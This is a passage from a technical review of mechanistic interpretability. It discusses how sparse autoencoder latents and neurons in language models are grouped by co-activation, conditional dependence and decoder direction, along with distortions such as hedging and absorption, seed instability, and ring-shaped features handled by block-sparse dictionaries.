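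Numbers this large rule out coincidence, but they don't measure how close the match is. With 16,000 latents, even a loose match would lie many standard deviations from what shuffled labels produce. Random directions are also a weak baseline. A latent's encoder usually detects a pattern similar to the one its decoder writes, so latents with similar directions tend to respond to similar text whether or not the model organises its features into lobes.

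The lobes are best understood as topics, although Li and colleagues describe latents that fire in the same documents as functionally similar. For some purposes a topic is enough. Before training a model on a dataset of preferred and rejected answers, Bhalla and colleagues used their 814 groups to look for themes that were more common in the preferred answers. That comparison doesn't depend on how the model would combine the latents within a theme.

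### Single tokens pick out shared codes

When the window is a single token, two latents must respond to the same word or part of a word to be grouped, so sharing a topic is no longer enough. This makes a group more likely to consist of latents that jointly describe one thing.

Clarke and colleagues built graphs of this kind, using the Jaccard coefficient, for several layers of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. Most latents had no links. A minority were active together more often than expected from their separate frequencies, and many other pairs were active together less often. One of the strongest sources of co-activation in Gemma was the special token that marks the beginning of a text, so the researchers excluded such tokens from the counts.

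For one layer of GPT-2 small, Clarke and colleagues compared SAEs with between 768 and 49,152 latents. Wider SAEs had fewer and smaller groups. Some decline is inevitable, because the number of active latents per token levels off at about 30 as the SAE gets wider, so each latent is active on fewer tokens and fires with any other latent less often. But pairs that fired together more often than expected by chance also became rarer. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a small SAE has to combine general latents, such as "red" and "circle", where a larger one can have a specialised latent for "red circle". If so, some of the groups exist because the SAE is small, and they may not correspond to any unit in the model.

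The clearest example is a group in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B that is active on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. Based on the text that activates them, four of its latents represent "one of", "one of" a stated number (as in "one of five members"), "some of" and "all of". Combinations of these latents represent other quantities. For example, "most of" activates both the "some of" and "all of" latents. When the "some of" latent is stronger, the phrase tends to be something like "many of", and when the "all of" latent is stronger, it is closer to "almost all of". The "one of" latent is active on all of these phrases, even "all of", which its label does not suggest.

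This comes close to showing that latents need to be read as a group. The mixtures are predictable from the separate meanings, and both which latents are active and their relative strengths matter. But the pattern depends partly on the SAE. Another SAE for the same layer has about 22 latents active per token instead of 80, and its corresponding group separates the phrases more sharply and seems to rely less on mixtures.

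A latent can be misleading when viewed on its own, as a group in the first layer of GPT-2 small shows. The activations of its eight latents form a ring in the order of the days of the week. Seven of the latents each stand for one day. The eighth looks like a second latent for Tuesday if you see only its top examples, but within the group it marks any day written without a space in front of it.

Other groups seem to reflect ambiguity. In GPT-2 small, several latents respond to different uses of "how", including degree ("how difficult this issue is") and questions ("How did you guys meet?"). More than one is active on a fragment such as "how I train you", which could be a question or part of a statement. A similar group in Gemma has separate latents for apostrophes that mark the possessions of named people, unnamed people such as "the sellers", and objects.

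Clarke and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they suggest that this kind of co-activation might be used to measure a model's uncertainty about what a word means. If the model's activation lies between two directions, an SAE will often need both latents to reconstruct it, whatever the model does with the result. Nobody intervened on these latents to see whether the balance between them affects how the model continues. The examples also came from a manual search for interpretable groups of five to seven latents in Gemma, where groups were generally less interpretable, so we don't know what share of all groups would look this coherent.

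### Removing links that a third latent explains

Any pairwise score can be high just because both latents fire in the same kind of text, as in the earlier example of contracts. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 tokens are in contracts, and one latent is active on exactly those tokens. A latent for legal vocabulary is active on 500 of them and a latent for numbered clauses on 200. Within contracts the two are independent, so both are active on 100 tokens. Over the whole sample, only 10 such tokens would be expected by chance, and phi is 0.29, which is high enough that a researcher would probably link the two.

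A conditional-dependence graph leaves out such links because it connects two latents only if one helps to predict the other when the rest are known. Once we know a token is in a contract, the probability that the vocabulary latent is active is 0.5, whether or not the clause latent is active. The graph would therefore connect the contract latent to both the vocabulary latent and the clause latent, but would not connect those two to each other.

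With thousands of latents, researchers need an efficient way to find these links. The standard method is nodewise LASSO, from the statistics paper *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*. It takes each latent in turn and predicts its activation from the activations of the others by minimising

$$\sum_t \Big(z_{ti} - w_0 - \sum_{j \neq i} w_j z_{tj}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j \neq i} |w_j|$$

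Here $z_{ti}$ is the activation of latent $i$ on token $t$, and $w_j$ is latent $j$'s weight in the prediction. The second term is the same kind of penalty that keeps an SAE's activations sparse. It pushes most weights to exactly zero, and the latents with non-zero weights become the neighbours of latent $i$.

In 2026, *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* applied this to SAEs for Gemma models. The procedure first narrows down the candidate neighbours of each latent. It then runs the LASSO on repeated samples and uses comparison data without real relationships to judge which links could be accidental. The graphs were sparse and stable across samples, and many neighbourhoods contained latents with related meanings. Neither cosines between directions nor ordinary correlations explained these neighbourhoods well, so the method seems to find structure that simpler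 scores miss.

Some links appeared for both general web text and a biology dataset, while others appeared for only one of the two. A graph therefore reflects the corpus as well as the model, even if it is stable across samples of the same text.

The method has its own weaknesses. A missing weight corresponds to conditional independence when the variables are normally distributed, but SAE activations are zero on almost every token, which is far from normal. The method can also control only for latents that are in the dictionary. If the SAE had no contract latent, legal vocabulary would still help to predict numbered clauses, and the link between them would remain. If two latents are near-duplicates, the LASSO may keep one as a neighbour of the latent it is predicting and drop the other, even though both are equally related to that latent.

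Conditioning can even add links. Suppose one latent is active exactly when a text mentions rain or snow, and mentions of rain and snow are otherwise unrelated. If this latent is active and the text doesn't mention rain, it must mention snow. Conditioning on this latent therefore makes the rain and snow latents help predict each other, though they didn't before.

### Grouping by direction alone

Researchers can also group latents by the cosines between their decoder directions. This is quick and doesn't require a corpus, because the directions are part of the SAE's weights. A common choice of algorithm is HDBSCAN, which finds regions where many points lie close together and labels everything outside them as noise, so it doesn't force every latent into a group. But with thousands of directions in a space of thousands of dimensions, most latents may have no close neighbours, and HDBSCAN may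 label most of the dictionary as noise.

Grouping latents by direction can bring together some that grouping by co-activation would separate. For example, latents for "northern", "southern" and "western" may well point in similar directions, although few tokens activate more than one of them.

In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) proved that the directions of latents don't constrain their co-activation, or vice versa, even in SAEs that reconstruct activations perfectly. Suppose a latent for the word "bank" is replaced by two with the same direction, one active only in news and the other only in fiction. Their cosine is 1, but they never fire together. A and B in the earlier example with six latents always fire together, but their directions are at right angles. The match that Li and colleagues found in Gemma between directions and co-activation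 is therefore a tendency of one trained SAE, and a researcher would have to check for it again in another.

Similarity between two latents' directions also doesn't show whether one affects the other. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that two latents in an earlier layer can jointly activate a latent in a later layer even when neither has a direction similar to that latent's. A search for the nearest direction would miss both.

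There are few good tests of which grouping is better. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) compared three ways of grouping 2,048 latents from GPT-2 small. It scored the groups by whether their latents respond mostly to the same kind of token, such as letters, digits or symbols. Grouping by lists of the tokens found around each latent's strong activations scored 0.854, grouping by which of those tokens occur near one another scored 0.760, and grouping by direction scored 0.754.

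The result is weaker evidence about directions than it seems. The researchers assigned each latent's kind using the same token lists that the winning method used, which gave that method an advantage. A latent's direction might also reflect its meaning or its effect on the output, neither of which this test measured.

### Influence, use and alternatives

The co-activation scores are all symmetric, so they cannot show which of two latents influences the other. Within a single SAE there is usually no such influence, because the encoder computes all the latents for a token at once from the same activation vector. One latent can affect another only at a later layer or token. Even then, a correlation between latents in different layers may only mean that they are copies of each other. Winnicki and colleagues therefore built a second graph with directed links, using a transcoder to connect latents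 in one layer to latents in the next.

Co-activation also doesn't show whether the model uses what the latents represent. One way to get closer is to change what is counted. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, worked with the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, meaning the individual units of its MLPs, and counted how often two neurons mattered for the same prediction. They scored each neuron by

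$$a = \left| h \, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial h} \right|$$

where $h$ is the neuron's activation and $p(\hat{y})$ is the probability of the model's most likely next token. This estimates how much the log probability would change if the neuron were switched off. A neuron that is strongly active but has no effect on the prediction scores 0.

Across 10 million prompts, Shilov and colleagues took the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and linked neurons that appeared together far more often than expected from their separate frequencies. They ran the Leiden algorithm on the resulting graph. They also removed 17 neurons that were among the most important on more than a fifth of prompts, which are the counterpart of the English latent above.

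One of the resulting groups has six neurons, each in a different layer, that make words beginning with a vowel more likely after "an". When Shilov and colleagues switched off these six on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", the probability of the model's top prediction changed by 0.42 on average. Switching off six randomly chosen neurons usually made almost no difference. The graph alone couldn't have established this, because two neurons can matter for the same predictions without depending on each other.

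Co-activation is weakest at finding alternatives, which are latents that serve the same function in different contexts. A latent for "Monday" and a latent for "Tuesday" almost never fire on the same token. If each is active on 100 of 10,000 tokens and they never fire together, their phi is −0.01, the same as for latents for recipes and court rulings. The lack of joint activations also doesn't prove that the two latents are mutually exclusive, because chance predicts only one, and two unrelated latents of this frequency would have none about 37% of the time.

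Latents for alternatives, such as the days of the week, can still end up in one group if they each fire with the same other latent. In GPT-2 small, the days are connected through the latent for a missing space. This grouping depends on the shared latent and can leave out a single member. Clarke and colleagues found a similar group for the months, but it lacked May, although the SAE had a latent that seemed to represent May. In Gemma, a group for number words included "two" to "ten" but not "one", whose latent rarely fired with the others.

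Some measures of causal similarity have the same limitation. Suvorikova and colleagues compare what happens to the model's output, token by token, when each of two latents is removed. If the output responds to small changes in the same proportion on every input, their measure equals

$$\text{causal similarity} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_i h_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[h_i^2]\,\mathbb{E}[h_j^2]}} \times \cos(\text{effect}_i, \text{effect}_j)$$

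where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the two latents' activations, and each effect is the change in output per unit of activation. The first factor is a co-activation score, close to phi for rare latents that are either on or off. If two latents never fire together, it is 0, and so is the causal similarity, even if their effects are identical. That is the situation of C and D in the six-latent example. Finding such a pair requires comparing the effect of C on the tokens where C is active with the effect of D on the tokens where D is active.

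## How correlated features distort a learned dictionary

Latents C and D in the six-latent example never fire together because no ordinary text activates both. In a trained SAE, two latents can also fail to fire together on text that contains both of their features, because one latent partly represents the other's feature as well as its own. Co-occurrence between features therefore affects what the latents represent, before anyone measures how often they fire together.

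### Splitting, absorption and hedging

In feature splitting, a wider SAE has several specialised latents where a narrower one has a single general latent. The separate latents for the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't" probably result from splitting.

In absorption, the general latent also stops firing wherever a specialised latent fires, and the specialised latent represents both the general feature and its own. One general latent, for example, is left representing US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

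*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a different fault, which affects SAEs with too few latents. In hedging, a latent for one feature also includes part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own.

Hedging and absorption can both occur in a small invented example. Suppose feature $f_1$ means that a token is in computer code, and $f_2$ means that the code is Python. Their directions are at right angles, and each has strength 1 when present. Python tokens, which have both features, make up 10% of all tokens. Other code makes up 20%, and the rest have neither feature.

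Take an SAE with only one latent. Let its encoder and decoder share a single direction $u$ of length 1 and leave out the biases, so that the reconstruction is $\hat{x} = (u \cdot x)\,u$. The average squared error is then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 = 0.4 - u^\top M u, \qquad M = 0.2\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + 0.1\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.3 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

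The 0.4 is the average squared length of $x$. The error is smallest when $u$ is the top eigenvector of $M$, the direction $M$ stretches most. That direction is about (0.92, 0.38), which is 22.5 degrees from $f_1$.

A latent for $f_1$ alone would reconstruct other code perfectly but have a squared error of 1 on every Python token, or 0.1 on average over all tokens. The blended latent has an error of 0.15 on other code and 0.29 on Python, or 0.059 on average over all tokens. A penalty on the number of active latents would be the same for both, because each fires on the same 30% of tokens.

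An SAE with two latents can reconstruct everything perfectly by having one for each feature. But it can do equally well if the first latent fires only on code other than Python and the second writes both features at once. This absorbed version needs fewer activations, so the sparsity penalty favours it:

| Dictionary | Average error | Active latents per token | Phi between the latents | Cosine between the latents |
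|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per feature | 0 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Two latents with absorption | 0 | 0.3 | −0.17 | 0.71 |
| One blended latent | 0.059 | 0.3 | – | – |

The features and the text are the same in all three rows. Grouping by co-activation would link the two latents in the first dictionary but not in the second, while grouping by direction would link them in the second but not in the first. With the blended latent, nobody would see that there was a second feature.

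### Correlation sign and dictionary width

Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with one latent on two artificial features, this time including the biases. The biases allow the latent to blend in a negative amount of the other feature. To see why, suppose the latent fires exactly when $f_1$ is present. The best constant offset then contains $f_2$ in proportion to how often it appears without $f_1$, and the best direction for the latent is

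$$f_1 + \big[P(f_2 \mid f_1) - P(f_2 \mid \text{not } f_1)\big]\, f_2$$

If $f_2$ is rarer than usual when $f_1$ is present, the offset adds too much of it, and the latent improves the reconstruction by subtracting some. The signs in the experiments agree with this formula:

| Relationship | How often $f_2$ appears with $f_1$ | How often it appears without $f_1$ | What the latent blended in | Did a stronger sparsity penalty help? |
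|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | Nothing | Not needed |
| $f_2$ appears only with $f_1$ | 20% | 0% | Some $f_2$ | No |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | Some $f_2$ | Yes |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | A negative amount of $f_2$ | No |

The penalty helped only with the ordinary positive correlation, because in that case the blended latent adds activations by also firing when $f_2$ appears alone. An SAE with two latents learned both features correctly, whether their correlation was positive or negative. Hedging therefore requires only correlated features and too few latents, while absorption requires one feature to appear only when the other does.

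The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues had to measure hedging indirectly. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, added 64 latents to each, and continued training both the expanded SAEs and copies without the added latents. If an old latent had blended in a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's direction should change along the new latent's direction. The researchers measured this change and subtracted the change along 64 random directions.

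By this measure, hedging was far more severe in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but some remained with 65,536. The layer and the number of active latents mattered much less. Random directions set a low baseline because all real latents tend to lie along directions in which activations vary a lot, so some of the small excess in the widest SAEs may not be hedging.

In one case, the researchers added one latent to an SAE that had 8,192 latents. The new latent responded to web-page code that loads style sheets. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that appears mainly in links to style sheets.

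Making an SAE wider reduces hedging but worsens absorption. Chanin and colleagues used a nested dictionary to balance the two problems against each other, but didn't eliminate either.

### Too few active latents

An SAE with enough latents for every feature can still blend features if too few latents are allowed to be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) demonstrated this with five artificial features, of which two were present on average. One of the five was correlated with each of the other four.

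An SAE with an average of two active latents learned all five features exactly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started another SAE from this correct solution but limited it to an average of 1.8 active latents. Training moved it away from the solution, and the latents for the other four features each came to include some of the first feature. When the correlations were negative, each included a negative amount of it. Most topics in language rarely occur together, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect that a latent for French poetry, for example, might contain a negative amount of Harry Potter.

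Blending of this kind can make latents look related when the model's features are not. Suppose two features are unrelated to each other but both correlated with a third, and the three features' directions are at right angles to one another. If the latents for the first two each tilt 22.5 degrees towards the third feature, each has a cosine of 0.38 with the third feature's latent, and the two have a cosine of 0.15 with each other. Li and colleagues found that latents in Gemma that fire together tend to have similar directions. Some of that match could come from SAE training rather than from the model.

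In a larger test with 50 features, 11 were present on average. When only 5 latents were active, every latent in the SAE was wrong to some degree. When 18 were active, the SAE also blended features, but many latents were still correct.

The SAE limited to 5 active latents had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features under the same limit had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given number of active latents, which would rank the correct dictionary below the learned one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when the limit is too low, small changes away from the correct dictionary can reduce the error, so an SAE that starts with the correct dictionary moves away from it during training.

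To find the right number of active latents per token in language models, they used the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents. In the artificial data, this average was lowest when the number of active latents was correct. In SAEs for two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below about 200 active latents per token. Across more than 100 tasks, small sets of latents also detected labelled concepts best when about 200 latents were active per token.

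Many published SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents per token. Clarke and colleagues found their groups for phrases such as "some of" in SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B that have about 22 and 80 active latents per token. If the right number for that layer is near 200, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests suggest, the latents in both groups may be blends of features.

The estimate of 200 is rough. For another Gemma layer, the average cosine barely changed over a wide range of active latent counts. At 750 active latents, some latents seemed cleaner than at 200 and others seemed worse, so one number may not suit every latent.

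### Retraining from a different random start

SAE training starts from random values, and a different random seed gives a different dictionary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only the starting values. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token. The researchers counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if the cosine similarity between its direction and that of any latent in the other SAE was at least 0.7.

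About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. The cosine threshold of 0.7 is generous, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees. In the example with code and Python, the absorbed latent that writes both features has a cosine of 0.71 with $f_1$, so it would count as a reappearance of a latent for code in general.

The unstable latents fired on fewer tokens and responded more often to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones still degraded the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

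The unstable latents were more reproducible as a set than individually. Their directions span a subspace, meaning all the vectors that can be built by combining them. The main directions of this subspace in one SAE accounted for a second SAE's unstable latents almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions did.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had their own directions and reappeared in nearly every run. The other 20 lay in one plane, and their latents reappeared only about a quarter of the time because each run divided the plane along different directions.

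The subspace in GPT-2 is much less specific than a plane, since its effective size was about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable latents. The result also covers all the unstable latents together, so it doesn't show that a small group, such as the one for "of", would span the same subspace in every run.

The exact list of latents in a group is therefore the part least likely to stay the same when the SAE is retrained. A good check would be to train a second SAE, group its latents the same way, and compare the subspaces the groups span and the tokens they fire on. If these match, the group is probably not an artifact of one training run, even if its members differ.

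A latent that reappears across seeds can still be incorrect. The one-latent example has only one best direction, so SAEs with different seeds would all learn the same blend. In GPT-2, SAEs with 32 active latents had a larger share of stable latents (62%) than those with 80 (50%), even though a low limit on active latents causes blending in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments. But stability does reflect something about the model. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, although automatic descriptions of them could still score well.

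The amount of training data also affects which latents an SAE learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Under strict one-to-one matching, only 2% of latents matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction at 50 million tokens was already close to the reference's, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the individual latents would reappear.

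### Using neurons as the units

A model's neurons are fixed once the model is trained, so they don't depend on an SAE's width, seed or sparsity. Researchers turned to SAEs because many neurons are polysemantic, but several studies from 2026 argue that neurons may be usable units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs and used the neurons to trace circuits.

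Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. In an early image model, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the model were storing it there for later layers to recover. According to Cammarata, no later part of the model reads that combination of neurons.

Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons gradually extending to related cases. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function and another 7% have two related functions, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

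These figures come from preliminary checks, and Cammarata calls the overall argument a working hypothesis. The percentage depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. Murphy and Medin's example of the plum and the lawnmower suggests that a loose enough standard would give every neuron a single job.

A stricter test is whether a neuron's description predicts its behaviour. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in another Qwen model, then gave the descriptions to a judge model. The judge distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons had a single or dominant function, but they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

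Neurons can also look more coherent when judged by what they contribute than by what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that makes the word "John" more likely in two unrelated kinds of prompts, those about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and those about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure doesn't measure how often a neuron contributes different concepts on different occasions.

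In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons were about as good as trained methods for steering models, but usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Older image models provide contrary evidence. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image network, neurons were harder to interpret than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and gave a less complete account of the network. Cammarata attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1, another early image network, to its architecture. With an improved architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. AlexNet's neurons might be hard to interpret for the same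 reason.

What neurons represent also depends on a model's size. Cammarata found that a small version of the image network might have one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version has several specific ones, much as latents split in a wider SAE. Even if each neuron represented a single concept, neurons would need grouping. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts.

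A model can need a very large number of neurons to process each token. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92% of activations among most of their model's neurons, which raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the increase in loss within the same 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The largest model has 62 layers, so it needs roughly 4,600 neurons per layer on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend about 200 active latents for an SAE on one layer of a smaller model.

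## Dictionaries that learn groups of features

SAE latents and neurons are separate units that researchers have to group afterwards. Some newer dictionaries have groups built in, so training determines which directions go together. They are based on the idea that one feature can need several directions. The standard example is the days of the week, which form a cycle. A single direction would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends of a line.

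### Features with more than one dimension

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for such features in ordinary SAEs. They clustered latents from SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by the cosine similarity of their directions. For each cluster, they set every latent outside it to zero, reconstructed the activations, and examined the resulting points. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, one cluster produced a ring with the seven days in order. Two other clusters also produced rings, one of the months and one of the years of the twentieth century.

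Clustering by direction can find a ring because SAEs represent the ring with many latents spaced around it, and neighbouring latents have similar directions. A chain of similar pairs therefore runs all the way around. Two directions are enough to describe every point on the ring, but most points would then need both latents. The sparsity penalty is lower with many latents, only one or two of which are active at each point.

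A two-dimensional cloud could still be two separate features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into two parts that either vary independently or are never active together. Their examples are latitude and longitude for independent parts, and dog breeds that each have their own direction for parts that are never active together. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible.

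Real activations rarely fit these definitions exactly, so the researchers measure how close a feature $f$ comes to each kind of split:

$$S = \min_{\text{rotations}} I(a; b), \qquad M_\epsilon = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\left(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\right)$$

The separability index $S$ is the mutual information between the two parts $a$ and $b$, minimized over rotations. It measures how much knowing one part reveals about the other. The mixture index $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of points that fit inside one narrow band, with $\epsilon$ set to 0.1. If two features are never active together, all the points where one of them is off lie in such a band. An irreducible feature therefore has a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$.

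Suppose the seven days are equally common and equally spaced on a circle. However we turn the axes, a day's horizontal position gives at least 1.95 bits of information about its vertical position, and no narrow band holds more than two of the seven points, so $M_\epsilon$ is 0.29. If four seasons are arranged the same way, we can turn the axes so that the points form an upright square. The horizontal position then gives no information about the vertical one, so $S$ is 0, and $M_\epsilon$ is 0.5. The seasons' ring therefore counts as reducible, even though the seasons are a cycle just as the days are. Irreducibility is a property of the cloud of points and doesn't by itself show how a model uses them.

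When Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 clusters from GPT-2 by the two indices combined, the cluster for days ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th. The months cluster ranked 105th when they combined the indices differently. They found few other high-ranking clusters that they could interpret, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

To test whether models use the rings, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". GPT-2 has the ring of days but answered only 8 of 49 correctly, about as many as random guessing would. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29, and both did much better on a similar task with months.

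In Mistral and Llama, the researchers moved the activation at the day's token to another day's position on the ring and replaced the rest of it with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. When they placed the activation at other points inside and outside the ring in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle. The angle depends on both coordinates together, so this is better evidence for a two-dimensional unit than the shape of the cloud is.

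The researchers had fitted the planes containing these rings to the task. They also tested the intervention on the plane from the SAE cluster in layer 8 of Mistral. On average, this left the original answer's score 2.01 below the new answer's, compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. When they used the same planes in layer 6, the SAE plane still gave a gap of 2.32, while the plane fitted to layer 8 had almost no effect. The cluster therefore captured something the model uses, although the SAE had not been trained specifically for calendar arithmetic.

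### How ordinary SAEs divide up a ring

Rings are one kind of concept manifold, a curved shape along which a concept varies. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied several manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B, including those for colours, temperatures, days and years. They distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. It can capture the manifold with a few latents that are active together all along it, shatter it into regions with a separate latent for each, or dilute it over many overlapping latents, some of them redundant.

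Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE and found mostly dilution. Reconstructions of each shape kept improving as they added latents, even when the latents far outnumbered the dimensions the shape occupies. Among the latents for calendar years, some fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others encoded the decade. Different sets of latents can cover the same shape equally well, which may be one reason SAEs trained with different random seeds learn different latents.

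The researchers then tested whether five measures of similarity could recover groups of latents they had already identified. Cosine similarity did poorly, even though Engels and colleagues had used it to find their rings. Two latents on opposite sides of a ring don't point the same way, so cosine similarity can only group them if there are enough latents in between. The test was small, with three latents each for colours, days and temperature.

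One of the two measures that worked best comes from the Ising model in physics. It codes each latent as $s_i = 1$ when active and $-1$ when not, and fits

$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the dependence that remains between latents $i$ and $j$ once the others are taken into account, as in a conditional-dependence graph. It is positive when one latent is more likely to fire if the other does, and negative when it is less likely to.

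Bhalla and colleagues group latents with strong couplings of either sign, so the method can find alternatives such as "Monday" and "Tuesday", which co-activation scores miss. But latents for unrelated topics, such as recipes and court rulings, also rarely activate together, so a negative coupling justifies a closer look but doesn't establish that two latents belong in a group. The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still consider it a workaround, because many latents contribute to more than one concept, which blurs the groups.

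### Keeping or dropping whole blocks

A block-sparse dictionary avoids the need to reassemble a ring. Before training, the researchers divide the latents into blocks of equal size, for example 4,096 blocks of six. For each token, the encoder computes a short list of numbers $p_g(x)$ for every block $g$. The dictionary then keeps the $k$ blocks whose lists have the largest norm, or length, and sets the rest to zero:

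$$T(x) = \text{the } k \text{ blocks with the largest } \lVert p_g(x) \rVert_2, \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{g \in T(x)} D_g\, p_g(x)$$

The columns of $D_g$ are the directions that block $g$ can write. Every number inside a block that stays on can take any value, positive or negative, without a penalty.

A circle of radius 1 shows why this removes the incentive to cut a ring into pieces. Suppose an ordinary SAE has latents spaced evenly around it:

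| Dictionary | Average penalised size with exact reconstruction | Largest error with one latent or block active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 latents | 1.27 | 0.71 |
| 8 latents | 1.05 | 0.38 |
| 16 latents | 1.01 | 0.20 |
| One block of 2 directions | 1 | 0 |

The penalised size is the sum of activations for separate latents, and the norm for a block. For the ordinary SAE, both columns improve with every added latent, so training rewards further splitting whether it penalises activations or limits how many latents can be active. The block already reconstructs every point exactly, and its norm is the same all around the circle, so adding directions would improve neither column.

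Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a general version of this. Let a feature fill out $d$ dimensions at size $t$, and let an SAE use at most $k$ latents for it, with $k$ less than $d$. To keep the error below $\epsilon$ everywhere, the number of latents must grow at least in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{t}{\epsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

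With one latent active, halving the error on a ring takes about twice as many latents, and halving it for a four-dimensional feature takes about eight times as many. If $k$ is at least $d$, $d$ latents are enough. But Dalili and Mahdavi also proved that a penalty on the sum of activations favours extra latents even then, at least when the feature is spread evenly over a sphere and the penalty isn't too strong.

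In a block-sparse dictionary, the individual latents in a block have no fixed meaning, because we can rotate the block's axes without changing its norm or what it can reconstruct. Only the block as a whole is worth labelling. Co-activation within a block is also not evidence of functional integration, because the dictionary switches all the block's latents on and off together.

### Blocks in image models

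Block-sparse featurizers, the best-known recent version of this design, were introduced in work on image models. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) first tested them on artificial data made by adding together points from known shapes. The best-matching block recovered between 93% and 97% of the variation in each shape, compared with 53% for a latent of an ordinary SAE.

Researchers had long known that the image model InceptionV1 has neurons that each detect curves at a narrow range of angles. A single dictionary block covered every angle. In DINOv3, a newer image model, one block tracked how much sunlight reached an object, whatever the object was. The DINOv3 blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when Fel and colleagues allowed them 16.

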